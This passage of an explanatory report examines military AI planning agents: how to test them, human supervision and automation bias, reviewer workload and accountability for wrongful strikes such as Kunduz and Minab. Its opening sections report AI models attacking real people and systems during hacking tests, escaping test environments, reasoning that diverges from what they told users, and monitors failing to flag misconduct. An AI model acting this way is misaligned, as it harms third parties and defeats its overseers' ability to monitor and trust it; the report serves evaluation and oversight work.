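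Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. If so, the incidents revealed little about how the models would behave elsewhere. The company revised this explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards justifying its actions. In the original run, another model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. A tester who had seen only the original run would have been too optimistic about its behaviour.

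A separate British case shows how easily a few trials can miss such behaviour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models, deliberately allowing internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who tried the challenge ten times would have had a better than 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But the risk varied greatly between models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the worst case from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

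The institute's researchers also edited the summary of Mythos 5's work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. It found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

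The year's incidents did not all have the same cause. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected theirs to the internet. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal behaviour this serious. The testers had sampled the wrong situations, never including a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and offered no permitted way to succeed. The one hint was that, of two versions of Mythos 5 the company had trained, the one without some extra training in respecting limits did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company chose that version anyway, because the difference was within the usual variation between runs and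 employees found it more usable. It now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct.

The incidents also support the doubts about automated judges. In the worst case, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But withholding the reasoning can also remove useful evidence. UK AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and examined runs in which it continued sabotage that it had already reasoned about. In 65% of those runs, the model's reasoning didn't match what it told users.

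It is hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in about a third, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

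These were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A planning agent could still meet some of the same conditions, including a task with no legitimate solution and unclear limits on what it may do. It would also go through many exercises before a war. Armed forces commonly mark exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and an agent that behaves well on marked messages may behave differently on unmarked ones. Testers can remove the marking to make an exercise more realistic, but this removes one of the safeguards that keep a simulated strike order from reaching a real launcher.

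## Whether a person can supervise the system

When tests can't establish how an agent will behave in a war, officials usually offer reassurance that a person will be there to stop it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Human control helps only if the person can recognise a bad proposal and is in a position to refuse it. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with pilots, plant operators and students. They have studied soldiers far less, and people supervising AI agents very little.

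### In, on and out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" if the system can't act until she approves. She is "on the loop" if the system acts on its own while she watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if it acts and no one can intervene in time. These terms describe the person's role in the process, but not what she knows or how long she has to decide.

People also use the "loop" terms loosely. Tadross and Jonker's "on the loop", for example, gives commanders more than a veto. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, a column that favours AI agents, proposes that the next great arms treaty verify "human-on-the-loop" safeguards, but doesn't explain what an inspector would look for. Psychologists also call an operator "out of the loop" if she has lost track of what the automation is doing, so the term can apply to an officer who is formally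 in the loop.

Two other phrases concern the quality of the person's involvement.

| Phrase | Who uses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Officials describing current US targeting | Whether the approver has the time and information to refuse |
| On the loop | Vendors and officers who want faster operations | Whether the supervisor will notice a problem before it does harm |
| Out of the loop | Critics of autonomous weapons; psychologists, in a different sense | Whether limits that people set beforehand count as control |
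| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The Pentagon, in Directive 3000.09 | Who decides what is appropriate, and at what stage people must exercise judgment |
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many governments in the UN talks | What makes control meaningful |

Writers who call for meaningful human control don't always define it. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call for such control over force and argue that autonomous agents should not be the "primary drivers" of military command, but they don't give a test for whether human control is meaningful.

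International texts specifically address the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The American-led Political Declaration on military AI calls on states to train personnel to reduce this bias, and a draft from the UN talks in May 2025 calls for measures to detect and correct it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

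### What a supervisor needs

Richard and colleagues draw the requirements for supervision from human factors research. A supervisor needs an accurate picture of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it stops being reliable. She also needs the authority to intervene, enough time to do so, and few enough things to watch. Richard and colleagues do not assess how a tester could prove that a headquarters meets these conditions, since that would take experiments on people as well as software.

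An agent makes it harder for an officer to keep an accurate picture of how the system behaves. Its behaviour can change as its memory builds up, so training her once is not enough. Delegation also hides assumptions from her, since one made by the supply subagent may reach her only as a date in the final plan. Explanations help in some tasks, but they take effort to read and can increase misplaced trust if they only make a recommendation sound plausible. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the designs that best reduce automation bias make users check the output independently.

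A commander may have the authority to overrule the AI on paper and still find it risky to use. The Cipher Brief column raises the question of what happens to a commander who ignores the AI and then suffers a defeat. If her superiors punish her, other commanders will learn to follow the software. Rejecting a good proposal is also harder to defend than accepting a bad one, because the officer has only her own judgment to cite and can't point to the system.

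In the studies of remote supervision that Richard and colleagues cite, the time available was consistently among the best predictors of how well people took over from a machine, and often mattered more than their experience. When an agent keeps reassigning units as their status changes, the number of items each officer has to watch depends on how much the agent produces rather than on how many officers are on duty. Officers therefore have the most to watch during the heaviest fighting, when they also have the least time for each decision. Early studies suggest that people supervising software agents cope by checking selectively and guessing where trouble is likely.

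### Taking over when automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. The average correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for awareness of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A headquarters makes this change when it replaces a map of detections with a ranked list of options.

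Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how 204 students handled automation failures in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted conflicts (pairs of aircraft that might come too close), and the student decided what to do. For the other half, it moved the aircraft apart by itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took longer to resolve those six. In both groups, students caught fewer of them after their workload or fatigue had risen. Students did better when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, although in an earlier experiment rising trust had slowed people down.

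Results from students in a laboratory may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory on expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the theory. The dispute matters for military headquarters, where trained people also do complicated work. But a power plant behaves much the same way from year to year and its operators rehearse its failures, whereas staff using a planning agent may never have seen it fail.

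People may also have difficulty planning jointly with a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with 30 people on a dynamic control task. People and software that generated options jointly did significantly worse than either did alone. The experiment is small and long predates language models, but it is a reason to test the officer and the agent as a pair instead of assuming that they will perform better together.

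### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, a participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change her answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

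Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI could therefore make staff easier to mislead than no course would.

However, switching answers to follow advice is not always a mistake, because people who are guessing lose little by it. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

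In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to get the right answer, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for that. Military training may explain the gap, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

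Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which is probably too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Many of them presumably had the right answer already and saw no reason to change it. If the figure were right, aversion would be a much bigger problem than bias.

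The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A certificate could likewise make staff officers more willing to accept an agent's proposals, whether or not the evidence behind the certificate justified it.

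The Israeli evidence comes from a much larger military sample. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

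This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply obey software. But the experiment measured how willing people were to approve, not how well they caught mistakes. People may be warier of a machine than of an analyst and still check both too little. Participants who know they are being studied may also take more care than an officer with 200 targets waiting.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 trainee officers in Australia played the gunner of a remote weapon. They watched 12 short films and decided whether to shoot the person approaching. Some films carried labels like those of an AI vision system, which might correctly mark a rifle or mislabel a camera as one. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference to the decisions.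 The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see the person for themselves. By contrast, an officer reading a planning agent's shortlist usually can't see a proposed target, such as a fuel depot, for herself, and the agent may have chosen all the evidence she is shown.

### Patriot, Aegis and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe went wrong, and established practice encouraged crews to default to the automated settings. The operators' trust therefore came partly from how their organisation worked, and telling them to be more careful would not have changed that.

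The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A general rule to distrust the computer, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner.

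The most disputed recent case is Lavender, an Israeli system. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes it as helping to identify combatants from patterns in their behaviour. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage a reader quotes on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. Many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

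The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. That would be a different failure from automation bias. If the rules allow a strike on someone who is probably a fighter, a reviewer can follow the rules carefully and still approve attacks on people who are not fighters.

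If the reports are accurate, the reviews were short largely because of choices about staffing and priorities, since the number of names alone would not have required such speed. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 people working twelve-hour shifts could finish in 26 days.

### A thousand targets in a day

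The same arithmetic can show how many reviewers a headquarters needs. If it receives N proposals over a period T, and a proper check takes time t, the number of people who must be on duty at once is

R = N × t / T

With 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours, a single reviewer on duty has 86 seconds for each. In that time she might look at one image and read a few lines of text. The table shows how many reviewers are needed for checks of different lengths, assuming nobody takes a break.

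| Time for each check | Reviewers on duty at once | Reviewers needed for two 12-hour shifts | Targets that one reviewer on duty could check in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 22 | 96 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 42 | 48 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 84 | 24 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 168 | 12 |

How long a review should take depends on the target. Five minutes may be enough for a rocket launcher in an empty field. For a building in a city, a reviewer may have to compare its outline with the no-strike list, find out how old the latest report is and ask who else uses the building, which could take hours. Even so, a large headquarters could supply enough reviewers for many of the rows in the table. Forty-two reviewers would be a small fraction of the 2,000 people who once supported this kind of work.

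Averages do not show peaks in demand, however. Suppose that half of the 1,000 targets arrive in four hours, and the 11 reviewers on duty spend 15 minutes on each. They will review 176 of the 500 in that time, and the last target in the queue will wait more than seven hours. A mobile launcher will probably have left by then. The commander can let such targets go, bring in more reviewers or, most easily, shorten the check.

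Sorting the targets by risk would save a lot of time. If 700 need five minutes each and 300 need half an hour, nine reviewers on duty are enough, compared with 21 if every target gets half an hour. But if the agent does the sorting, it may assign a five-minute review to a clinic it has mistaken for a warehouse, and a reviewer is less likely to notice the mistake in that time.

### What a human approval adds

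Supporters of agents argue that people should not spend their attention on work that software does well. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI could, in a perfect world, take over technical details and leave people more time for larger choices, such as whether an operation complies with the law of war. Some experimental evidence supports sharing the work. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants identified targets significantly better with automation whose actions they had to approve or could veto than by hand. Software can also catch human errors, as Aegis could have done in 1988 if the crew had heeded its data.

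Whether officers get the extra time depends on their commanders. A staff that used to check 100 targets a day can use an agent to check the same 100 more thoroughly, or to get through 1,000. In the American debate, advocates of agents mostly cite speed and volume, so the second use seems more likely.

Critics think approval under those conditions becomes routine. Trabucco and Larsen warn that the volume of data could overwhelm human oversight, and Richard and colleagues add that if officers approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. An essay on the "triage trap" in War on the Rocks (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that an AI-enabled workflow may keep some options from ever reaching the commander. This differs from automation bias, in which she sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. The essay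 blames the software less than institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty, so a better interface alone would not solve the problem.

Checking targets one at a time also doesn't address whether a force should attack so many. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could find only so many. In his illustration, a human process produces 100 targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. Even if every approval were lawful, the total destruction could far exceed what was possible before. He and Yuval Shany have suggested stricter limits on civilian harm for strikes that rely on such systems, or allowing strikes that harm civilians only when the target is high-value. This part of his argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that armies without AI might cause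 similar destruction.

The critics' objection about missing options is the hardest to answer, because extra time doesn't help an officer who doesn't know what is missing. A headquarters can reduce the problem by having a few analysts work from the original reports without seeing the agent's output. This brings back some of the work the agent was meant to save, but far less than checking everything twice would.

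### Measuring oversight

A headquarters can find out how well its reviewers work, but not from how often they approve. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are faulty. Four reviewers might handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Faulty targets rejected | Sound targets rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 100% |
| Rejects one in 50 at random | About 0.4 of 20 | About 20 of 980 | 98% |
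| Checks carefully | 18 of 20 | 2 of 980 | 98% |
| Rejects one in five at random | About 4 of 20 | About 196 of 980 | 80% |

A reviewer's approval rate does not show how well they catch faults. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the faults can have the same approval rate as one who rejects one target in 50 at random and catches 2%. A low approval rate does not prove careful review either, since a reviewer can reject a fifth of the list and still miss most of the faults. Campagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in medicine. In 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, the rate of agreement with AI, which reached 81%, did not reveal differences in how much the AI had influenced the clinicians or whether they had been right to rely on it.

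To calculate the share of faults that reviewers catch, someone has to know which targets are faulty, and the most direct way to know is to plant some faults. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could move a target's coordinates by 200 metres, attach an outdated photograph or remove a report of civilians nearby. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted faults, the best estimate of their catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Even if they catch all 50, they could be missing up to about 6% of similar faults.

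Planted faults have to be rare, or reviewers will look for them harder than they look for real ones. If one in every 100 proposals contained a planted fault, a headquarters that handles 1,000 proposals a day would collect 50 results in five days. That would be enough to judge the team but not any one officer, because each of the 22 reviewers would have only two or three results. The faults also have to be harmless, so it is safest to plant them in a training copy of the queue. A planted target in the live queue could reach a launcher if the software meant to block it failed.

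These tests mostly show whether people accept bad proposals. The experiments by Horowitz and Kahn have the same limitation, because they couldn't measure what people overlook when the software doesn't alert them. To test for that, an exercise team could delete a good course of action from the agent's shortlist and see whether anyone asks for it. It could also give the original reports to a second staff without the agent and compare that staff's list with the agent's.

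Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Ten rejections for outdated imagery would point to a data feed that needs repair. A month with no rejections would also be a reason to look more closely. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* suggests that units document system flaws and users' mistakes the way the services already report mishaps. Independent analysts should also re-examine a random sample of approved targets at length, because a record of rejections omits any faults that everybody missed.

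Tests with planted faults become more necessary as agents improve. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes how more reliable automation makes a supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively. A reviewer who sees one real fault a month gets little practice at finding faults, and planted ones can provide more.

The share of planted faults that reviewers catch also depends on the test conditions. Reviewers who catch 90% in the morning may catch far fewer at the end of a night shift. If the share falls to 60% once more than 40 targets an hour enter the queue, the headquarters knows roughly how fast it can let the agent work with its current reviewers.

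## Who answers for a wrong strike

Reviewers who catch 90% of faulty targets still let one in ten through. If one of those is a clinic, people can reach different answers about who is responsible because they are asking different questions. A prosecutor wants to know whether anyone committed a crime, the victims' government may want compensation, and the reviewing officer's superiors will check whether she followed procedure.

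### Four kinds of answerability

| Kind | Who answers | What they must have known or done | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | An individual | Took part in an unlawful attack with intent or, in some courts, recklessness | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A military superior | Knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them | Prison |
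| State responsibility | A country | Its forces broke an international obligation | Compensation, apology |
| Professional or contractual accountability | An officer, official or company | Fell short of a duty in orders, regulations or a contract | Reprimand, dismissal, damages |

Criminal guilt depends heavily on the attacker's state of mind. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but honestly and reasonably mistaking a civilian building for a military target is not, even if the strike kills many people. Recklessness falls between the two and means going ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court.

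Command responsibility applies only when subordinates commit a crime, as when a general learns that her troops are murdering prisoners and does nothing. Software can't commit a crime. If a planning agent proposes a clinic as a target and every officer reasonably believes it is a barracks, there is no crime that the general failed to prevent. If she approved the strike herself, she can still be held responsible for that decision.

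A state is responsible when its armed forces break international law, even if no individual is guilty. But much of the law on targeting requires feasible precautions rather than perfect results, so a force that took every feasible precaution and still hit a clinic may not have broken the law. States also sometimes pay compensation without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

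### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what she could reasonably have believed at the time, not by how the attack turned out. Trabucco and Larsen trace this standard to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had acted on the information he had. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties.

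Using information reasonably includes knowing when to distrust it. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander with reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it at once, even if ordered to use it. They also conclude that an Israeli commander couldn't escape blame for civilian deaths by pointing to Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other fixed targets, because officers review and authorise each recommendation. That review establishes that people made the decision, but not that any particular person made it unreasonably.

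It is less clear what information counts as available. Suppose an agent reads a report that a building has become a clinic, gives it little weight and leaves it out of the summary. The report is on the headquarters' servers, but the commander has no sign that it exists and could hardly have used it. But she might have known from the test results that the agent sometimes omits such reports.

Trabucco and Larsen recommend telling Danish commanders how developers trained and tested a system, and what risks it carries, so that they can meet the standard. This information would help commanders judge the system's advice and make it harder for them to plead ignorance. Trabucco and Larsen expect the standard to rise as people demand more certainty from decisions made with advanced software.

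### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there will be cases in which nobody is to blame. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), which is about weapons that choose their own targets. Applied to a planning agent, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can contribute to a wrongful death that no person foresaw or controlled.
2. A person is to blame for a death only if she foresaw or controlled it.
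3. So no person is to blame for such a death.
4. The agent isn't to blame either, because nobody can meaningfully punish software.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The argument is weaker for decision support, because the officer who approves a target could have refused it. She controls the outcome in that sense, so the argument depends mostly on what she could foresee.

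The second premise is too strong. A driver who reads messages at the wheel doesn't foresee that a particular child will step into the road, but she is still to blame because she could have foreseen that kind of accident. If the premise requires only that a person could reasonably have foreseen such a death, far fewer deaths fall into the gap.

A common answer is that the commander is responsible because she chose to rely on the system. If the test results imply about one failure a week at her headquarters, she can expect mistakes, though she can't know which targets they will affect. Whether she is to blame depends partly on her alternatives. A manual process might fail more often, or her superiors might have given her no choice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest a system can take the blame for its failure despite having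 had little control over it.

Institutions can also assign duties in advance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) divides them among designers, who build the system's basic logic, commanders, who set the limits of the mission, and supervisors in the field, who can override or halt it. This ensures that somebody has to answer, but a duty is only fair if its holder can carry it out. A supervisor with 86 seconds for each target can do little with the power to override. Duties can also leave gaps between them. If the agent's link to the no-strike list breaks over a weekend, all three may reasonably think someone else was watching it.

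The third reply is that the state remains responsible whether or not any individual is held responsible. This is mostly right, and it matters to victims who need compensation. But it doesn't satisfy people who think a particular person should answer for a death, and it gives victims little if the state denies a breach and no court can hear the claim.

The remaining gap consists of cases in which everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. Armies had such cases long before AI. Agents may make them more common by dividing information among more people and programs, so that nobody has enough of it to see the danger.

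### The Kunduz hospital

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates days earlier.

US Central Command published its investigation the following April. Afghan forces had requested a strike on an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had occupied. The gunship took off early, without a full briefing, and its data link failed in flight. After it moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the target coordinates led its crew to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description and found the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original position, its sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital. About a minute before firing,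 they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the hospital's coordinates were on it.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, for failures that contributed to the attack. It suspended one officer from command and gave the others reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. Central Command accepted that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because none of them knew the building was a hospital. The United States made condolence payments and offered money for rebuilding, but did not agree to the independent international inquiry that MSF wanted.

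Suppose instead that an agent receives the same data. It finds that the coordinates point to a field, searches nearby for a building that fits the description, and proposes the hospital with a precise location and a clear photograph. Its connection to the no-strike list is down, so no warning appears, and an officer approves the target.

The state's position would hardly change. The case for individual discipline would weaken, because in 2015 the crew knew that the coordinates and the building didn't match. In the agent's version, the software resolves the mismatch, and perhaps no person sees it. The officer might still deserve a reprimand for failing to check the list. Investigators would also have to examine the engineers who let the agent replace a location without reporting it, and the authority that approved the agent without requiring an alarm for a lost connection. Some of those people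 might work for a company, where a general's reprimand would have little effect.

A working agent might also have prevented the attack. The headquarters had both the coordinates and the list, and a conventional program can check one against the other in a fraction of a second. Software might therefore make hospitals safer even if it makes responsibility harder to trace.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* cites Iranian officials as saying that more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting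 push* (2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall appeared between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016.

The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its report, and officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

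Most of what is public about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials, many of whom spoke to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) summarises their account. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which kept listing the site as a Guard facility. When negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Intelligence officers, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site and remained confident that it was military. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, who did not review the site.

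Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that, according to officials in March, investigators had looked at AI but thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Former officials gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The later Bloomberg account lists overreliance on AI among the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The earlier and later accounts could both be right if an outdated record caused the error and trust in the software was one reason nobody rechecked it.

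No published finding establishes that Maven, or any language model, proposed the school as a target. Semafor notes that the military has mostly designed its AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab base was neither. The widespread use of AI in the campaign doesn't show that AI selected this site, but it would also be wrong to rule AI out of the whole campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. A senator quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, however, saw no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting at all, though she wanted confirmation.

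A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, didn't adequately verify it, and was reckless about a known risk of hitting a civilian building. Reuters' report of the findings doesn't mention AI. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, although Central Command had denied attacking that city.

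President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. That addresses an accusation of intent but not one of recklessness, and the same is true of Central Command's reasoning on Kunduz. The UN finding is limited as a basis for prosecution because it attributes awareness of the risk to a country, while a prosecutor would need to show that a particular person was aware of it. One analyst had reportedly noticed the changes at the site, but the people who reviewed the target reportedly believed it was a base.

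### What an investigator would need

The Minab investigators could at least find the analyst's note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the note as one of two central failures in the inquiry, along with systems that didn't communicate. With an agent, the equivalent might be a search result that the software read and discarded within a second.

Annett and Giordano propose continuously archiving a system's actions, the sequence of its decisions and its operators' inputs. An investigation would need more than the user's request, tool calls and final answer that ordinary agent software often logs.

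| What the investigator asks | Record needed | What ordinary logs often lack |
|---|---|---|
| What information did the agent have? | Each source as it stood at that moment, with its date | The old entry, once someone has updated the database |
| What did it leave out? | Search results and options that it dropped | Whatever didn't reach the final answer |
| What did it carry over from earlier work? | The contents of its memory at each step | Notes that it has since rewritten |
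| Which system was running? | The exact model, instructions, settings and connections | Changes that the supplier made without notice |
| What did the officer see and do? | The screen, the time she spent and the files she opened | Everything except her approval |

Saving all the text an agent processes would take little storage. At 1,500 targets a day and 60 steps for each, an agent takes 90,000 steps a day. If every step involves 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes of text, the total is about 36 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Images would add a great deal. Secrecy is probably harder to manage than storage, because the archive would bring together material that intelligence agencies normally keep apart.

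The Cipher Brief column on agents advises procurement officers not to buy from vendors whose "proprietary reasoning" is difficult to audit, and calls for software to log why it chose one course of action over another. Such a log is useful, but the reason a model gives for its choice may not be the real cause. Investigators can learn more by restoring the agent to the moment before the error, changing one report and running it many times. Anthropic did something similar after its models broke into real systems. This method works only if someone has kept both the records and the model.

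### What the supplier answers for

A headquarters can record all of a commercial model's inputs and outputs and still be unable to examine the model itself. The developer usually controls the model's weights, its training data and many of its test results, and may treat them as trade secrets. A contract can require the developer to preserve each version and give investigators access to it. Without such a clause, investigators depend on the cooperation of a company that may be at fault.

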